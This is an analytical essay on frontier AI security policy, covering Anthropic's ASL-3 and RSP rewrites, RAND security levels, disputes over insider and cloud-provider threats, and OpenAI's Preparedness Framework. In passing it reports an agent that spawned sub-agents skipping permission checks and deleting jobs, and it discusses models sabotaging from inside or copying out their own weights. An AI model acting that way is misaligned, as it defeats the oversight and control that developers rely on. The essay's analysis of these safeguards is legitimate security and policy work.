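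Anthropic (2026) lists this change as "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. The changelog gives reasons for it under each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addresses. The weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that the relatively few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. At the entry-level research threshold, Anthropic was mostly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

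The critic who objected to the research threshold also objected to this reasoning, because a model stolen for commercial reasons can still spread to people who want weapons. The policy doesn't define a system that processes weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the exclusion covers a few dozen employees or most of the technical staff. The exclusion also removes a useful check, since employees who know something about security can ask themselves how they would steal the weights, but have no grounds to complain that it's too easy if the standard doesn't promise to stop them.

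The timing made the critic suspect that Anthropic's defences had not met the old requirement. That is possible, but the change doesn't prove it. The policy allowed temporary substitutes, such as keeping the weights on a dedicated, isolated network, and Anthropic could have relied on one. It also published the new text with a comparison to the old one, which suggests it was not trying to hide the change. Still, Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it, and outsiders cannot check whether it would have met the earlier one.

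### How the main controls work

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls but described only some of them. It planned them around six kinds of attack: compromising staff devices, suppliers' software, offices, or cloud systems, gradually expanding someone's limited access, and copying the data. Four controls get the most attention, and each applies at a different stage of an attempt to reach the weights.

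An allowlist protects staff laptops by blocking every program that Anthropic hasn't approved, whereas an ordinary virus scanner blocks only programs it recognises as malicious. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the allowlist should stop any program inside it from running. Anthropic claimed only that the allowlist and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can also get around the allowlist by misusing an approved program.

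An intruder who gets past a laptop's defenses might try to change the company's own code, for example to weaken a security check. Anthropic requires each change to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure to carry a cryptographic signature that ties it to a known person. It has also made specific teams responsible for critical parts of the code, and it requires extra reviews for some changes. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, to limit delays for engineers.

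Two-party control protects the weights directly. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over a single account, or a dishonest employee acting alone, should be able to request access but not get it. Anthropic therefore has a defence against many of the insiders it excluded on 14 May, though it doesn't promise that the defence is good enough. Two employees working together could defeat it, and so could one who gives a colleague a plausible reason for access.

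The last control, the egress limit, applies when the other three have failed. Anthropic described those three as common practice at security-conscious organisations and the egress limit as more experimental.

### What an egress limit buys

An egress limit turns the size of the weights into a delay for the thief. Anthropic has published neither the size of its models nor the limit it set, so the figures here are only illustrative. With a model of 2 terabytes and a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying takes

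$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

At 10 megabytes per second, transferring the weights takes about 2.3 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that compressing the weights shortens the transfer.

The delay is worth something only if somebody notices the theft before it is complete. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the security team has a 5 percent chance each day of spotting the transfer. The thief's chance of finishing is then

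$$0.95^{23} \approx 0.31 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.95^{2.3} \approx 0.89$$

for the slower and the faster limit. At a tenth of a megabyte per second the transfer takes 231 days, and the chance falls below one in 100,000. A developer gains far more by tightening a loose limit tenfold than the factor of ten suggests.

RAND's example limit of 1 percent of the weights' size per year is much stricter than any of these figures. For 2 terabytes of weights, the limit is 20 gigabytes per year, or about 630 bytes per second, which is roughly 1,600 times slower than 1 megabyte per second. A public service couldn't send answers to all its users at that rate. RAND suggested the limit only for servers on which staff run their own code.

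Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". In its launch announcement, the company wrote that it expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise got deep into its systems. This suggests that the rates of May 2025 were not yet that low. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out which data normally leaves its systems, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot. It also saw the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary. None of these measures hinders the theft of a disk from a data centre.

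### Staffing and audits

The standard came with an expectation that roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 percent, which Anthropic counted as meeting the commitment. That figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, which the company didn't define. If one in 25 of the people counted held such a role, the share working directly on security would be just under 5 percent.

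Anthropic named four certifications that required outside audits. SOC 2 Type 2 tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, ISO 27001 covers information security management, ISO 42001 covers AI management, and CSA STAR Level 2 covers the security of cloud services. Many ordinary software companies hold some of these. They are evidence of an orderly security programme, but they don't test whether an organised crime group could steal model weights.

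The public knows least about the more relevant audits. Outside experts examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic didn't name the experts or publish their findings. It also hires penetration testers, who attack its systems with permission, and pays people who report flaws. The standard required only *plans* to audit the programme, including a check on a sample of the controls and tests by well-known experts.

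Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether the measures were sufficient. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, before going ahead. The policy also provided for a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but it did not require anyone independent to confirm that the weights were safe.

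Anthropic acknowledged that some work was unfinished. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so in May 2025 some systems or people were still exempt from some of the rules. Every large company has such exceptions, but their number and location matter because an attacker needs only one that leads to the weights. Anthropic published no figures on them.

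### ASL-3 compared with SL3

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar names, although the two second levels nearly match. Anthropic defines ASL-2 security as a system that can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers, which is close to RAND's definition of SL2. The RSP cites RAND's report only as guidance to follow "where appropriate".

The comparison is uneven because RAND lists concrete measures and Anthropic mostly describes aims. The 2023 version of the RSP had a more detailed list, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with broader requirements so that it could adapt the measures as it learned more. That is reasonable for the security team, but it makes the standard harder for anyone else to check.

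| | SL3 (RAND, 2024) | ASL-3 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | The same groups | Same aim |
| Insiders | Included, even those with access | Only those who neither have nor can request access to systems that process weights | Lower |
| Reading the weights | No direct reading, even by authorised staff | Temporary access after a second person approves | Apparently lower |
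| Number of people with access | Caps of 100 or 50, depending on the interface | "Minimization", with no number | Unknown |
| Egress limit | Example: under 1 percent of the weights a year, for one type of interface | Preliminary; rate not published | Unknown, probably looser |
| Cloud machines | A dedicated network; no machines shared with other organisations | "Logical separation" at partners | Apparently lower |
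| Programs on staff devices | Software inventory; strict allowlisting only from SL4 | Allowlisting | Higher |
| Decoys for intruders | Required | In place | Same |
| Sweeps for planted devices | Routine, for example monthly | Planned in 2024; not mentioned in 2025 | Unknown |
| Security staff | At least two dozen, or 5 percent if that is more | 5.2 percent, including adjacent roles | About the same |
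| Outside attack tests | Elite team with source code and employee credentials | Expert testers; their access not published | Unknown |
| Independent layers | Two | Not stated | Unknown |

Logical separation means that software keeps customers apart, even if they share a machine. This is normal in cloud computing, but RAND rules it out for weights from SL3 upwards. Anthropic left many controls out of its account, so its security could be better than it described. The rows marked "unknown" show where public information is missing, and Anthropic may have defences in those areas.

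Unlike the other rows, the row on insiders reflects an aim that Anthropic stated outright. RAND calls reducing the risk from insiders a key goal of SL3, so a developer that doesn't claim to stop employees with access isn't claiming to meet SL3. Judged by its aims, ASL-3 falls between SL2 and SL3, with a few measures from higher levels.

Leaving out these insiders also weakens the protection against outsiders. A criminal who takes over an engineer's account has the engineer's access, and the systems can't easily distinguish the two. RAND gave this as a reason for its strict rules for staff, which slow down both. Anthropic can't be highly protected against organised crime unless its controls would also stop most single insiders. Two-party control helps in both cases, but it still gives a person access to the weights, whereas SL3 keeps even approved staff from reading them directly. In October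 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights". In its account of May 2025, it didn't say whether researchers had these tools.

### Was Anthropic meeting its own standard?

Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued in November 2025 that the company fell short even of ASL-3. Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. The argument concerns the cloud companies that run Claude for Anthropic:

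1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in so many of these companies' cloud regions that its weights must sit in a large number of ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of the companies backed a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could tamper with the records.
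4. A competent team with that kind of access could get the weights out of a running machine.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had promised to stop. He didn't consider this reckless. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of stealing the weights, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he thought Anthropic should follow the RSP as written.

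Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered everywhere its models run, including cloud providers, and that the company had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss individual partners. Habryka asked whether this held even if a cloud company's executives were behind the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the 14 May change addressed this concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders.

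Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise thought the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. At the current level of capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough.

The dispute was then about whether an employee of Google can be an insider at Anthropic. Habryka thought a normal reader would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud companies who could access the machines. Karnofsky found the broader meaning natural, but said he had been thinking of people with *authorised* access to the weights, of whom the cloud companies had far fewer. He didn't know why the policy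 referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead.

This clarification revived the original problem, because most data centre managers and executives have no authorised access to Claude's weights. On Karnofsky's reading, they therefore aren't sophisticated insiders, and the standard does cover them. Karnofsky accepted that it covers partner employees who can reach the machines but lack this authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, though he said this wasn't his call and he didn't know all the details. By then, Anthropic's staff had argued both that the cloud companies' employees are out of scope and that the weights are safe from them anyway.

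Habryka has the stronger argument on the wording. The footnote that defines the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. A separate clause covers partners and requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the same criteria in a partner's data centre. It would be odd for the policy to treat a partner's staff as internal employees in the list and as outsiders in that clause.

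It is harder to judge whether such a theft would work. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud machines, which gives Amazon's staff no way to reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what data centres would need in order to resist such attackers, most of which was not standard practice. RAND's 2024 finding that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet withstand physical access also supports his argument. The Nitro design is good evidence that a single dishonest technician would fail, but weaker evidence that a company would fail if it decided to attack machines it built and owns.

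The motive is the least convincing part of the scenario. One sceptic objected that a theft would be a felony, could send executives to prison and would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical. Suppose that 30 percent of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of being caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value:

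$$0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$$

The theft pays if getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of that value, since a tenth of 30 percent is also 3 percent. These assumptions favor the thief, and a share price doesn't capture how much prison matters to executives. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. But the standard lists attackers by type, regardless of motive, so the low chance that Microsoft would try doesn't show that Anthropic kept its promise.

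He added, with little confidence, that the problem might have become much worse on the day he published, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. He believed Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now access the weights. He offered no direct evidence for this, the weakest claim in the post.

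Habryka wasn't sure that strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He argued that if rivals can steal a model, companies have less reason to spend $100 billion on training one, and a worried government can examine a stolen copy for dangers. He called such inspection a terrible substitute for real auditing but doubted that anything better would arrive soon. However, whoever steals the weights to inspect them can also use them. The argument also conflicts with Hobbhahn's plan, which depends on the developer keeping its lead.

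Habryka proposed that Anthropic add an explicit exception for its main cloud providers to the policy, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky promised to push for clearer text in the next version. He had also come to doubt that a policy should contain this much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

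## Anthropic's 2026 policy, with SL4 as a recommendation

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. For models that automate AI research, this version recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to reach a comparable level itself. Four revisions followed, and the latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

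### What Anthropic had required of itself

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the policy's single threshold for automated research in two. Version 2.2 kept the split and required ASL-3 security at the lower threshold and ASL-4 protection against states at the upper one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, treats ASL-4 security as the old policy's counterpart to SL4, but says Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

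In version 2.2, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so the company had to stop if ASL-4 security wasn't ready when a model reached the upper threshold. A footnote allowed an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements while pressing the US government to regulate.

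Anthropic's models were already close to the lower threshold when it rewrote the policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. This made little difference to the security of the weights, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protection, but it spared Anthropic from having to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The security requirement that the rewrite removed was the one at the upper threshold.

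### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is built around a table of four dangers. For each, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

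The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the policy's recommendations for the industry widens as models become more dangerous. For a model that helps amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft, and Anthropic expects its ASL-3 protections to meet that standard. For a model that helps experts make new weapons of this kind, the recommendation rises to roughly SL4, while Anthropic's own plan remains "at least as strong as" ASL-3. For a model that can automate research, the recommendation is again roughly SL4, but Anthropic's plan specifies no level of weight security. In practice, such a model would still get ASL-3 protection because it could almost certainly help with weapons too.

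### Two tests for automated research

Version 3.0 kept the old upper threshold, which was set at two years' worth of 2018–2024 progress in one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces it with two tests, and a model crosses the threshold if it passes either one.

The first test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. If these employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would pass. The closest public evidence comes from Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of substituting for researchers,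 compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. That is presumably well short of replacing the whole staff. Model 2's higher score also means that the weights most useful to a thief who wants to automate research may belong to a model that no customer has seen.

The second test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Progress has to reach twice the faster of the two, and it has to be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Two such years in one would give

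$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

times the effective computing power, instead of 9 times. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough.

The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, and AI brings it back to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, because $3^2 = 9$, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and in this case the earlier trend might just continue.

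That is a sensible way to watch for runaway progress, but it fits theft less well. A stolen model's value to a rival depends on how much research the model can do, and a chip shortage at Anthropic doesn't reduce that. A model could double the speed of a rival's research and still be below the threshold at which Anthropic recommends SL4. The issue isn't remote, since METR put Anthropic's speed-up at a factor of about two in October.

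### What the recommendation asks for

Past the threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves are backed by "top-tier states". Anthropic thinks this would "likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". That is probably too low. As Brass argued against Hobbhahn's plan, a top-tier state would make stealing such a model a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to resist that.

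The standard depends on who might plausibly steal the weights. Under an exemption in Anthropic's policy, countries and companies that have joined a credible, industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, so the exemption doesn't currently help anyone.

The recommendation is much stricter about insiders than ASL-3. It covers even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, and calls for controls that would stop the company's chief executive and most privileged engineers from getting around the rules on internal use. These controls would also hinder the secret fine-tuning that Hobbhahn warned about.

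Anthropic's own plan for the same row has two main security elements. It will complete "moonshot" research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The rest of the plan covers tests of the models' alignment, attacks on its own misuse filters, and public risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. The logs could help a great deal in catching a thief. But Anthropic could carry out the research part of the plan just by finishing the projects, and still be far from SL4.

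### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the split when it announced version 3.0. One came from RAND, whose 2024 report called strong protection against states "currently not possible" and expected it to need help from the national security community. However, RAND was describing SL5, whereas Anthropic moved SL4 into the industry column. RAND also had doubts about parts of the SL4 benchmark, but those doubts don't show that a developer with Anthropic's money couldn't meet it alone.

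The other reason was a collective-action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do, so if Anthropic paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its influence on safety. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Applied to theft, the argument has some force. Imagine three developers with equally capable models, each with a 30 percent chance of losing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one model leaks is

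$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

If Anthropic alone made its weights impossible to steal, the chance of at least one theft would fall only to $1 - 0.7^2 = 51$ percent, and Anthropic would have paid the whole cost. But if one developer has a clearly better model, thieves will concentrate on that developer, so its security matters far more than anyone else's.

Anthropic allows for this in an appendix, which lists three situations that depend on competitors:

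- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk is contained, along the lines of the industry column. It will delay development as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again with a delay if necessary.
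- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The second promise applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it. The first is more substantial, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead, and in a close race it would rarely have clear evidence. SL4 will therefore probably remain optional for Anthropic if several developers reach automated research within months of each other, which looks like the most likely situation.

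Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive because such a declaration has fewer consequences.

### Was a commitment dropped?

Many critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. In the online discussion, one recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said that, when deciding where to work, people had relied on the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the new text contained "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, and objected that Anthropic promises to make good arguments but decides for itself which arguments are good.

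The rewrite's defenders inside Anthropic pointed out that the policy had always been open to revision and had always contained some kind of escape clause. They had hoped that voluntary thresholds would become regulation binding every company, but said that political support had fallen well short of what they expected and that without it, one company restraining itself achieves little. One of them accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. A critic answered that the companies are partly responsible for how much political will exists, and that a company forced by competition to give up safety measures should say so as loudly as it can.

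Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, provided that the new transparency measures work. But they wrote that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments, because the old policy started from a high level of protection that Anthropic could lower if competitors did less, while the new one starts from a low level that Anthropic will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. They worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks, would use the change as an excuse.

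The critics are right about the policy's text. Anthropic had promised protection against theft by states at a stated point, and now it only recommends that protection. The practical loss is harder to estimate because the old promise didn't define its standard and included an escape clause. The promise was probably still worth something, since Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build its ASL-3 protections, which took a large effort across the company. An obligation that worked for SL3-like security might also have worked for SL4, which is more expensive and which researchers have even less reason to welcome.

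Anthropic could also have made stronger commitments without promising SL4. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, which Anthropic could commit to regardless of what OpenAI does.

### The Roadmap's security goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic itself grades, replaces the old obligation. The goals are not "hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Anthropic (2026) last updated the list on 19 October, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the earlier versions.

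| Security goal | Target date | Anthropic's verdict by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; two projects |
| Isolated research environment: list the components, estimate cost and time | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in substance |
| Prototype that proves which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
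| Central records of all critical development work, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| "A strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added |

One project that Anthropic considered in February but didn't choose was a trial in which all work with the models, including internal research and training, would go through interfaces instead of the raw weights. RAND's SL3 includes a ban on direct reading of the weights, so Anthropic was treating something close to an SL3 measure as a long-term experiment. Presumably, at least some of its researchers still worked with raw weights at the time. Other projects it didn't choose were confidential computing for the whole life of a model and continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, which both resemble SL4 measures.

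Of the two projects Anthropic chose, only the isolated environment mainly addresses theft. The other checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, to guard against an intruder who secretly alters or replaces the model. A prototype of this check runs on Anthropic's production systems. While building it, the company began signing all internal traffic of model outputs, and the signing has caught one harmless glitch.

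In May, Anthropic moved the first deadline for the isolated environment back by four and a half months to free people for the general security improvements. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was more hopeful. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for actual use in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the physical security that was part of the original goal, and it published no figures for the lost productivity. Anthropic then removed the goal from its list as completed, and has not replaced it with another dated goal for isolation.

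Delaying the project was probably the right decision because basic improvements, unlike a prototype, protect weights. The dates are more worrying, because Anthropic's main programme for hardening its systems runs until July 2027. The company thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. The amount of work is also growing, since the two areas it added in October, the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines themselves, matter more as it builds its own data centres.

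Complete records by New Year also look ambitious. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blog, describes an incident Anthropic disclosed. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. Much of the internal traffic in which models use tools was monitored at a rate of only 0.2 percent.

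### Weight theft in the Risk Reports

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and keeps the 2025 exclusions of insiders with access and of states that target the company. Anthropic explains that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic argued in May 2025 that protection against states wasn't needed, and by February 2026 it was saying that it didn't have this protection. That admission puts Anthropic fairly clearly below SL4 at that time, since SL4 requires being able to defend against targeted state attacks.

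The report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", a size that makes the limit on outbound data more effective. It lists ten controls, half of which limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password or login token. For example, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems with weights, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The systems also reject requests from unapproved locations, so an attacker can't use an employee's stolen token from their own network. These measures are strong against criminals, who often start with stolen credentials, but less effective against a state that has placed someone inside the company or can exploit a flaw in the login system.

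In August, Anthropic repeated that state attackers were out of scope and added that no frontier developer meets the bar of defending against them. According to ai.rud.is, it also gave three reasons why theft will become harder to stop. First, Anthropic is adding computing capacity at several providers, and security is more developed at some than at others. Second, AI is improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Third, each barrier against other ways of exploiting a model, such as checks on customers or measures against training a copy on its answers, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

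Misusing access to a model is still easier than stealing its weights. In spring 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report also considers theft by the model itself and argues that Anthropic would notice and contain an attempt. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he saw no reason to expect the damage to be small if Model 2 did so.

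Outsiders have limited means to check this. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it hadn't done so for the August report. That report lists the same ten controls, with caveats on six, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't say which controls they concern.

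## OpenAI's security promises, insider case and employees' warnings

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy from December 2023. It calls for stronger safeguards, including protection for the weights, as models become more capable. Neither this framework nor the document OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules names a RAND level, so outsiders have to compare OpenAI's measures with RAND's levels one by one. In autumn 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, and five people told Reuters about years of security warnings inside the company.

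### Security at "High" and "Critical"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

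For self-improvement, the thresholds work like this:

- A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. At that speed, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

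Five times is a high bar, since Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. On the rough conversion from AI Lab Watch's figures, progress speeds up fivefold when staff become about

$$5^{1/0.48} \approx 29$$

times faster. Some researchers wanted SL5 at a tenfold speed-up. If they meant the staff, OpenAI's speed test would come much too late for them. The other sign might come sooner, but it requires a superhuman researcher, whereas Hobbhahn wanted SL4 for an AI that merely replaces a top one. A model that matched OpenAI's best researchers without surpassing them could therefore still have only High-level security.

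OpenAI's framework sets the same security requirement at the High threshold for all three kinds of capability. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so a High rating for self-improvement would add no new security requirements. It would add no other safeguards either, because security controls are the only safeguards the framework lists for self-improvement at this threshold.

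The framework lists no controls for the Critical level. OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 policy, which calls for delay only in certain competitive situations. But OpenAI sets the standard itself and can wait to write it until it needs to meet it.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. The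 board can reverse the decision.

### OpenAI's controls beside RAND's

An appendix to the framework describes the security practices for High models. OpenAI says these practices align with ISO 27001, SOC 2, the US government's NIST SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, and FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Like Anthropic's certifications, alignment with these standards is only weak evidence that weights are protected from theft.

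OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document, is more specific about weights. The table draws on both frameworks and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model it released in September 2026.

| Area | What OpenAI describes | Nearest RAND level | What would settle the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Weights encrypted in storage and in transit | SL1 to SL2 | Whether they stay encrypted while the model runs |
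| Access | Strong login checks, detailed logs and approval by several people | SL2 to SL3 | How many people have access, and whether they can read the weights directly |
| Changes to critical systems | Review and approval by several people | SL3 | Whether this covers all code around the weights |
| Staff | Screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity, an Insider Risk programme | SL2 to SL3 | How deep the screening goes and how often OpenAI repeats it |
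| Outbound data | Restricted by default where models run; detection aimed at weight theft | SL3 | The permitted rate |
| Testing | Attack exercises, penetration tests, outside audits | SL2 | Whether outside testers get source code and employee credentials |
| Layers of defence | Several overlapping barriers | Unclear | How many would hold if all the others failed |

On a generous reading, these measures amount to most of SL2 and parts of SL3, much like Anthropic's ASL-3. But Anthropic published a list of attackers it doesn't claim to stop, while OpenAI writes only that its practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's aim is broader than Anthropic's because it includes internal adversaries, but it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise, since it doesn't specify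 how strong an attacker the promise covers.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI promised isolated test environments, restricted network access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

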